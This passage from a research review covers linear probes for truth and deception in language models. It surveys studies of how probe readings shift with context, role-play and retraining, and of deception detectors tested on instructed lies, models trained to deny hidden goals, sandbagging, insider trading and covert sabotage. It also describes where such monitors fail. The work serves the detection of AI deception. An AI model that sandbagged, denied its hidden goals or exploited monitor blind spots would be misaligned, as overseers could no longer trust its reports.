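The readings moved in the right direction, and E3 (0.21) was much lower than E4 (1.36), so the probe mostly followed what the text asserted. But E2 was 0.90 and E1 was 1.04, so random characters moved the reading about as much as a relevant premise did. Some of the "unrelated" premises may have had a bearing on the question, because the dataset's makers had first ranked them as potentially relevant, but that can't explain the effect of random characters. Training the probe on examples with premises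 reduced E1 and E2 to 0.52 and 0.58.

A similar probe, tested on descriptions of pictures the model couldn't see, scored supported hypotheses 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.71 after a denied one. People can often guess the labels in this dataset from the hypothesis alone, and the probe may have relied on the same clues. Schouten and colleagues argue that a probe with incoherent readings has not revealed a belief, even if it is accurate on single sentences.

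They also found signs that the direction affects how the model processes premises. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" and then read the hypotheses along the same direction. Readings of supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted hypotheses rose.

### Three explanations for a changed reading

If a frozen probe's reading of a claim changes with context, the model may have changed its belief, or it may encode the same belief along a different direction. A third possibility is that the reading tracks the conversation's assumptions, much as a person can accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it. The next table shows the results expected under each explanation.

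| Test | Changed belief | Changed encoding | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe on unrelated claims in the new context | The changed reading remains | The old reading returns | The changed reading remains |
| Ask the model in the same context | Its answer changes | Its answer stays the same | Its answer usually changes |
| Change the speaker or end the pretence | The changed reading remains | The old reading doesn't return for this reason | The old reading returns |
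| Set a task that depends on the claim outside the pretence | The model uses the new claim | The model uses the old claim | The model uses the old claim |

No single test is enough. For example, a model with a motive to lie may change its answer while its belief stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that context changes how models encode truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle layers. A frozen probe should therefore depend less on context in the middle layers, although Ying and colleagues showed that directions at a wide angle can still give similar readings.

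A toy model suggests why readings might track presuppositions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appear with other true statements and false with false. Telling true statements from false ones helps predict such text, and the model learned to separate them linearly. A direction learned this way would naturally depend on what kind of text came before, but it is not known whether large models learn theirs the same way.

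### When the false claim isn't the last thing in the conversation

A reading can also fail because of where in a conversation researchers take it. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant making the statement. They then made longer versions by adding small talk after the statement. They call the false statements lies, but the conversations were written in advance, so the model had no intention to deceive.

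In Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the longer ones. Training on one of the short formats didn't solve the problem. The probes read the last token of the whole input, which in the longer versions is part of the small talk.

Probes transferred much better from short to long conversations when each conversation ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. The phrase slightly reduced transfer among short conversations. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also improved transfer to long conversations, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every input the same ending.

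This failure isn't evidence that the model changed its belief or forgot the claim. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so a probe that reads the activation at the end of the false statement will give the same score however long the conversation continues. The added phrase is useful when nobody knows in advance which sentence to check.

Even with the phrase, the probes weren't ready for practical use. Like Bürger and colleagues in their first test, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, so their results show how well the direction transfers, but not whether a fixed threshold would work.

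### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, repeated the same questions at different points in a conversation. After each turn, they added a yes-or-no question with one of the two answers, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

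where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. The margin is positive if factual answers score higher overall and negative if the order has reversed. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, so a shift in all the readings can't make it negative.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt that told Gemma 3 27B it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. After this prompt, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored non-factual answers above factual ones. A similar probe for ethics also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too. These probes may have been reading which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained the factuality probe on opposite-day questions as well, so that it had to identify the factual answer with or without the opposite-day prompt.

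The new probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one published conversation about whether a language model is conscious, and another in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Readings on general science stayed roughly the same, but readings on the topic of each conversation reversed. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way.

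| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The encoding probably did not change wholesale, because the same direction still gave stable readings on general facts in the same context. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly for its performance on general questions in these conversations, which favours stability, but the pattern was similar across later layers. The encoding could still have changed only for the topic under discussion.

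Their evidence favours role-play over a changed belief. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking, and a belief wouldn't normally change every turn. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings back towards the facts, but not far enough to make the margin positive.

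Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. Readings on the topic hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model. Having false claims in the context therefore isn't enough to reverse the readings. It seems to matter that the conversation presents the model as having asserted the claims, even if another system wrote its replies. Readings also reversed when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

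The reversals were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model is worse at using context. The longer tests excluded Qwen3 14B because it initially answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly. CCS, which doesn't use truth labels, did no better than the supervised probe. After long conversations, its probes often scored below chance even on general facts.

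The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction that predicted, just before the answer, whether the answer should be "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras in an empty chat, but more likely to say "No" after the chakras conversation. The effect on consciousness questions was more consistent.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a fixed range of readings always means "factual". A monitor that stops a conversation when the model outputs a statement the model represents as false could miss such a statement in a long role-play. They tested only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic, so their results don't show how often readings reverse in ordinary use. They also note that asking the question may change the role the model is playing.

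### A wrong answer on the second turn

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied a much smaller change of context, a single follow-up message. Models first gave short answers to factual questions. The user then asked again, agreed, or disagreed and suggested a wrong or right answer. Tran fitted a probe to the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer, to predict whether the first answers were correct. Tran then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to the second answers.

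Tran compared it with three other measures: the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of its answer (the exponential of the average log-probability per token), and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. The table shows their average changes for Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
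|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Disagrees, suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disagrees, suggests the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The probe rose by 0.64 on answers that the user had corrected, as a truth probe should. But it rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong when the user merely asked again, while P(True) rose by only 0.012 on the same answers. If all four measures captured the same confidence, they should move together. The probe rose even when the model repeated its wrong answer word for word. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks which answer the model keeps, and calls the score a persistence readout.

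The result is much less general than it first appeared. The probe's readings rose on answers that stayed wrong in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had fitted the probe to the first answers to the same questions. It separated right from wrong perfectly among those first answers and gave the wrong ones readings close to 0, so almost any change would have raised those readings. Tran then tested probes on questions they hadn't been fitted to.

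| Model | Change on wrong answers, user asks again | Change on wrong answers, user agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | negative | negative |
| Phi-4 | negative | negative |

The result held for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for Llama 3 8B also support it, after Tran removed text that the model had generated beyond its answer. It didn't hold for the other four models, including Qwen2 7B, for which both 95% intervals include zero.

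When the user suggested a wrong answer to Qwen 2.5 7B, the frozen probe became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. A general rise in readings on the second turn could explain the higher scores on wrong answers, but not this fall, because AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift together. P(True), which is based on the same model's output, stayed at about 0.86.

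A changed belief is a poor explanation for the rise on repeated errors, because the model had no new evidence, its stated confidence fell overall, and P(True) hardly moved. The rise also persisted when Tran refitted the probe on second answers, which counts against a changed encoding. But the analysis was exploratory, since the results supported neither of Tran's preregistered hypotheses.

The model changed its answers mostly because the user mentioned a different one. Asking again corrected none of the errors, but naming the right answer, without calling the old one wrong, corrected 57. Naming a wrong answer turned 77 right answers into wrong ones. These switches could reflect either a change in the model's belief or deference to the user, and the same ambiguity affects Ying and colleagues' sycophancy labels.

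### Frozen probes on retrained models

Further training changes the weights that produce the activations, so a probe fitted beforehand may no longer work. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this with truth probes and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, reports and other texts that describe an invented fact or behaviour as real.

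The experiment compared two ways of installing a behaviour with documents. Direct training trains the finished chat model on the documents. Grafting trains the base model on them, before its training as an assistant, and then adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The probes were built from the unmodified chat model and distinguished real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before any change. The table gives averages over four installed behaviours.

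| Model | Stage | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | After the documents | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | After training to conceal the behaviour | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After the documents | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After training to conceal the behaviour | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Frozen probes therefore stayed accurate in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The probe may still have been reading belief in Qwen3 despite the drop, because the model's outputs changed too. When asked whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, Qwen3 gave "real" a probability of 1% before training, 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting. Nutter and colleagues call this side effect reality drift. If the model had come to believe that fictional characters were real, a good belief probe should have lost accuracy against the original labels.

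But linear probes and outputs showed different drift in Qwen3. In the outputs, made-up entities seemed more real than before. After direct training, the average probability of being real, as read by the probes, rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up entities and fell from 76% to 60% for real ones. These shifts could reflect changes in how the model encodes reality as well as in what it takes to be real. To separate the two, one could refit the probe on unrelated facts in the retrained model and compare its readings with the frozen probe's on the same entities.

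A nearly unchanged AUROC doesn't rule out drift either, because AUROC can stay high even as two groups move much closer together. In Llama, the gap between the output probabilities for real and fictional entities shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 points after direct training, but the frozen probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model believes false facts that researchers have implanted. They implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B using persuasive system prompts, direct edits to its weights, or synthetic documents. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

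They fitted new truth probes on general knowledge in each altered model rather than reusing frozen ones. For each implanted fact, they counted how often the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Both prompts and synthetic documents produced this reversal for most facts, except the most obviously false ones. Because the probes were fitted in the altered models, a change in how those models encode truth in general is unlikely to explain the reversal.

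Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false fact, either through a prompt or through training on synthetic documents. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference to the implanted beliefs.

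A prompted fact can therefore have the same truth reading as a trained one but be much less stable, which suggests that the reading partly tracks what the prompt presupposes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that believed a false claim should also give it up after a good argument. Testing whether models used the claim in other tasks distinguished prompting from document training less well, since both prompted and document-trained models applied the false facts when writing code or making estimates that depended on them only indirectly.

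Some trained models also relied on a claim in one context and rejected it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A truth reading taken only while the model solves a problem wouldn't reveal this inconsistency.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test of whether any direction could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they hadn't altered, and trained probes on 59 topics at a time, testing them on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with documents, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

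The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the implanted facts that the probes detected. When Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe into smaller features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is consistent with the model treating the implanted facts as suppositions. Others responded to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the documents' style.

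## Do readings of honesty carry over to real deception?

Probes trained on lies that a model was told to tell often detect other lies of this sort, but many fail when the style, the kind of lie or the way the model came to lie changes. Probes trained on about 153,000 varied examples have transferred much further, including to models that deny having a hidden goal. Researchers don't yet know whether these probes detect a general concept of dishonesty, partly because they have few examples of models deceiving without being told to.

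Deception is the hardest test of transfer because the text alone is often not enough to label a statement as honest or deceptive. We can use an atlas to check whether Chicago is in Canada, but to call a statement a lie, we also need to know what the model believed when it made the statement. Two models may both say they don't know a user's gender when only one of them is lying.

The training examples also differ from real deception, because assistants rarely lie unprompted and researchers usually have to tell them to. A probe may then learn to recognise the instruction, or the dishonest character the model is playing, and both may be absent when a model lies for other reasons. Truth probes are no substitute, since Ying and colleagues' probes barely detected sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies.

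### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple instructed lies in Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on more realistic scenarios. One training set consisted of pairs of contrasting instructions, a design that Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reproduce in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the assistant begins with "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The last five words are missing, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

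The probe reads only the assistant's words, which are the same in both versions. But attention carries information from the system prompt to those words, so the probe might detect an intention to finish the sentence falsely or merely a trace of the word "deceptive". The other training set consisted of responses to role-playing scenarios.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test scenario in which the model plays a trading bot. The bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and if it trades on the tip, its boss later asks whether it had inside information. Another scenario tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their tests.

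They also chose a threshold that was meant to misclassify only 1% of ordinary responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code calculated this threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. Correcting this lowered the share of role-played lies detected from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

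### When does a test example count as deception?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack test examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways an apparent example can mislead.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to react to the name, without representing what those users believe. One can test this by changing what the user seems to believe and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, as a bluffing poker player's would if an opponent had seen the cards.

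The model may also be playing a role. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to act as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, wrote its reply like fiction, describing the agent's posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts from the same benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers. The insider-trading scenario is similarly ambiguous, because Alpha deceives its boss but the model may not be trying to deceive the real user.

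Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but it almost always stopped playing the benchmark's invented characters when told that it could stop role-playing. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim was sincere, and a deception probe should give that claim a low score.

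Mislabelled examples can lower a good probe's score, or raise the score of a probe that only detects role-play. Smith and colleagues consider testing for statements the model knows are false, instead of for deception. Researchers would then not need to establish what the model intends, but they would still need to establish what it believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are usually clear when that reasoning includes a plan to deceive, but they miss any deception the model doesn't write down.

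Cooney and colleagues tried to build tests with stronger evidence of belief. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version treats every user as a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, they checked whether the belief affected other tasks, for example by making the model use feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French. The gender models behaved as expected in 60% of cases in Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% in Qwen 3.6 27B.

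The next table compares two probes on instructed lies and on these trained lies. The follow-up probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer to a question about whether it has just lied. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Measure | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
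| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up probe | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four (measured by AUROC). Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat responses.

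The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the original model was only prompted, not trained, to keep the user's gender secret, the first probe's balanced accuracy was already close to 0.5, so the change in the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The follow-up probe still reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

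### Four ideas about how models encode deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, looked for the cause of such failures in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar tested four ideas about what they might be reading:

- a single direction shared by all kinds of deception
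- a subspace, in which several directions together carry the signal
- a cone, in which any mixture of certain directions counts as deception, as long as none of them is reversed
- the model's uncertainty about its next word, which might be higher when it lies

The results count most clearly against uncertainty as an explanation for the probes' scores. Its correlation with the scores was never stronger than 0.454, and removing its contribution lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

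Kumar also rejects the single direction, but one of the arguments doesn't show that deception needs several. A classifier that used only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five components were enough for more than 0.90 in every model. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the data vary along them, so the first may have little to do with deception. A linear probe also reads along one direction however many components it combines, and the linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect.

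The failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence. Kumar trained probes on the factual questions, on role-play, or on a benchmark in which models contradict their apparent beliefs, and tested them on the others. Refitting a probe at the layer that suited the new kind of deception didn't help in the two larger models, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. As with truth probes, though, a shared direction could exist that training on a single kind of deception doesn't find. The subspace idea was no better supported. Five or more components together recovered the signal, but no set of components passed Kumar's significance test.

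Changing the style of the models' answers had a large effect. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Training data | Tested on | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model seemed to encode deception less robustly with plain training data. Adding four styles to that data removed the difference, so the problem came from the training data rather than the model's size.

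The improved probes may still not detect deception. When told to answer falsely, the models answered correctly 29% to 41% of the time, and these answers were still labeled "deceptive". A probe that detected only whether the model was saying something false couldn't distinguish them from honest answers. It would rank those cases correctly about half the time, which would limit its AUROC to between 1 − 0.41/2 = 0.80 and 1 − 0.29/2 = 0.86. The actual probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have detected something that was present even when the model answered truthfully, probably the instruction to lie.

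### Letting the probe use fewer directions

If a probe fails because it relies on features specific to its training set, one remedy is to prevent it from using them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks, called "report" and "confirm".

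They first averaged the activations over each response and described each average by its position along the top 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations varied most. Probes trained directly on each test task with these 100 numbers had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contained the information needed for the tasks.

They then built a smaller set of components one at a time. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on role-play with the resulting set, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the test task. The test task's labels therefore influenced which components the probe could use, but not how it weighted them. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

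This search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that works without them. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, then asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

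| Components available to the probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the test task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the "confirm" task, so that task was uninformative. On the other two tasks, some components did transfer, but the ordinary probe relied most on others. Similarly, the probe in the earlier example relied more on commonness than on truth.

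The bottom row shows that a probe can learn useful weights from role-play data if someone has already chosen the right components. It doesn't show that those components encode deception, because the search may have selected features specific to the test task. But five components turned up in the searches for more than one task. Choosing components on insider trading and testing them on sandbagging, without further selection, would show whether they are generally useful.

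Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions without using any deception dataset. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to answer the same ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and as the default assistant. Averaging the activations over each character's answers gave one vector per character. They subtracted the overall average from these vectors and found the main directions along which they differed, u₁, u₂ and u₃. A new response with average activation z then becomes three numbers:

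(u₁·z, u₂·z, u₃·z)

The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. Probes trained on these three numbers transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on full activations, although some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. Results were similar for sycophancy and in an 8-billion-parameter model.

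With only three inputs, a probe has little chance to learn the quirks of a dataset. But role-play now defines the directions themselves, so the probe may detect that the model is playing a shady character rather than deception. The default assistant lies close to the honest group, so the probe may also miss a model that deceives while otherwise behaving like an ordinary assistant.

### Training on 153,000 examples

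*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and broadened the training data. Its dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, of which 152,980 were used to train probes. The labels avoid the question of intent by recording only whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, common knowledge or something earlier in the conversation shows that the statement is false, so the same labels work for any competent model.

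About three quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question about an earlier answer. This gives four combinations.

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

If all four cases are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts the label. A probe that detected only an instruction to lie would also fail, because a model told to lie can still admit that it lied. To succeed, the probe has to detect how the reply relates to what came before.

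Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on each of nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers. The most complex is a small transformer with about seven million parameters, which combines information across layers and tokens. At test time, they usually add a follow-up question and calculate

reading = score with "Yes" filled in − score with "No" filled in

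Like Lampinen and colleagues' margin, this difference is unaffected by a shift in all the scores, such as one caused by an unfamiliar style.

In the first test of transfer, AI agents received a task from the user and a hidden instruction to do something else as well. The probe had to identify every step from the start of the sabotage onwards. In the largest models, most probes had AUROCs above 0.90, and the best reached 0.987. Scores were much lower in the smallest model of each family.

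These agents were following instructions too, but a probe that detected only the hidden instruction couldn't have scored that high. For the largest Qwen model, the sabotage steps were compared with 11,021 steps from honest runs (65%) and 5,875 steps from sabotage runs before the sabotage began (35%). Such a probe would separate the sabotage steps from the honest runs but do no better than chance against the earlier steps, giving an AUROC of 0.65 + 0.35/2 = 0.83. A probe that also recognised later steps of a run could score higher, so the test doesn't completely isolate dishonesty.

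The second test used beliefs the researchers had elicited from each model. They asked an exam question ten times and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. They then supplied an answer key that either agreed with the model or gave a different answer. If the model switched and later said it would have given the new answer without the key, they counted the reply as false. The reply is false even if the key really changed the model's mind, because it is about what the model would have answered without the key. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most complex probe was close to perfect. As in Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, the false cases all involve a conflict between the model's own answer and a suggested one. But the probe hadn't been trained on this test, so it had no direct opportunity to learn to use that conflict as a shortcut.

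In a third test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. In every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated the answers that a language-model judge rated clearly false from those it rated clearly truthful, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. The judge assessed whether the answers were true, not whether the models believed them, so a good truth probe might have done as well.

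### The same denial, true or false

The hardest test used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours and one new model. The probes had to separate each model's false denials of its hidden goal from its honest denials of the other models' goals. The most complex probe had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. The models' preference between "Yes" and "No" separated the denials about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

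The new model promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. If the prompt describes a free customer, the model behaves as it did before training. When the model denies promoting Bird Labs, the denial is therefore false for enterprise customers and true for free ones, although the prompts differ only in the customer's tier. At a threshold that misclassified 2% of honest answers, the probe classified 94% of the enterprise denials as false and 2% of the free-tier ones. The reading seems to depend on what the model is currently disposed to do, not on the wording of the denial.

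Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe did poorly on the maths model because the model may not believe that it underperforms when nothing in the conversation brings the behaviour up. When they put one of the model's wrong answers to a maths problem before the question, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the wrong answer also contradicts the model's denial within the conversation, and the probe learned to detect contradictions of that kind. It may have done poorly at first because there was no such contradiction to detect, so the improvement doesn't show that it can read a belief that isn't evident in the text.

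It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the varied data. In a comparison with honest answers to control questions, the most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 across the seven earlier models, against 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex design therefore accounts for at least 0.08 of the 0.19 improvement, which leaves at most 0.11 for the data and other differences between the studies, such as the test questions.

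### A general concept or more special cases?

A probe trained on many kinds of lie might learn what they have in common, or it might learn a separate cue for each kind and succeed when a new lie resembles one from training. High scores on new tests could result from either, because with 28 sources there is a good chance one of them resembles the test.

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the number of sources while keeping the number of training examples fixed. With 6,000 examples, using several sources instead of one raised AUROC on the sabotage test by up to 0.049. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 sources to 28 changed it by at most 0.005. These results fit better with a signal that most of the sources share than with a special case for each source, because in that case adding sources should have helped more.

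But that signal may be narrower than dishonesty. Nineteen of the 28 sources use follow-up questions, and so does the sabotage test, so the signal could be specific to answering questions about one's own conduct falsely. The experiment also covered only one model and didn't include the hidden-goal test, where the text contains fewer clues to the deception.

Other results favour probes specialised for particular kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used to produce the training data explain 70% of a probe's performance, and that matching them to a specific kind, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved detection by 20% on average across ten scenarios. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) also recommends specialised probes over a universal detector. Variety alone doesn't guarantee improvement, since median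 balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when Cooney and colleagues replaced their standard instruction pairs with a more varied set.

Specialised probes could do better than a general one even if models have a general concept of deception, because each kind of lie may also have its own features, just as each topic seems to have its own features for truth.

Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by sorting the training examples by motive, format and source of evidence about belief, instead of by dataset. They would train probes on more and more of these groups, keeping the total number of examples fixed, and test each probe unchanged on a group that differs from all of them. A suitable test group would contain lies that models told without being instructed to and without a follow-up question, where the models' other actions show what they believe.

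| Change or test | General concept | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Add groups unlike the test group | AUROC rises | AUROC hardly changes |
| Add one group similar to the test group | AUROC rises a little more | AUROC jumps |
| True answers despite an instruction to lie | Probe reads them as honest | Result depends on the most similar training group |
| Sincere claims that are false | Probe reads them as honest | Result depends on the most similar training group |

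The last two rows matter because a rising AUROC could also come from a feature that merely accompanies most lies, such as an instruction to deceive or the falsehood of the claim. A probe for dishonesty should not respond to either when the model is saying what it believes.

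## Does a probe know more than the model's own answer shows?

A probe can be right where a model's written answer is wrong, but the model's output scores often contain most of the same information. In one controlled test, the model's written answers were no better than chance. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's output margin reached 0.89. Probes have a larger advantage on questions that invite misconceptions, and their estimates of the chance that an answer is correct are often better than the model's stated confidence.

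When a probe is more accurate than a model's written answers, researchers often take this as evidence that the model knows more than it says. But the probe may only be recovering information already in the output. The output margin (the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers) is a linear projection of the final activation, so a linear probe on that activation could reproduce the margin exactly. The probe could also learn a better threshold from its labels than the one the model uses. To show that the activations contain information the output lacks, a probe therefore has to outperform the margin, not just the written answer.

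### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their opening example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe on its activations favours "no". Some earlier studies had likened such cases to deception. Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

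- In confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the probe is confident and right while the model is confident and wrong. They kept the word from earlier work without claiming that the model intends anything.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model's answers do well on different questions.

The table gives accuracies for GPT-J. The last column combines the probabilities from the probe and the model in a weighted average.

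| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True-or-false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

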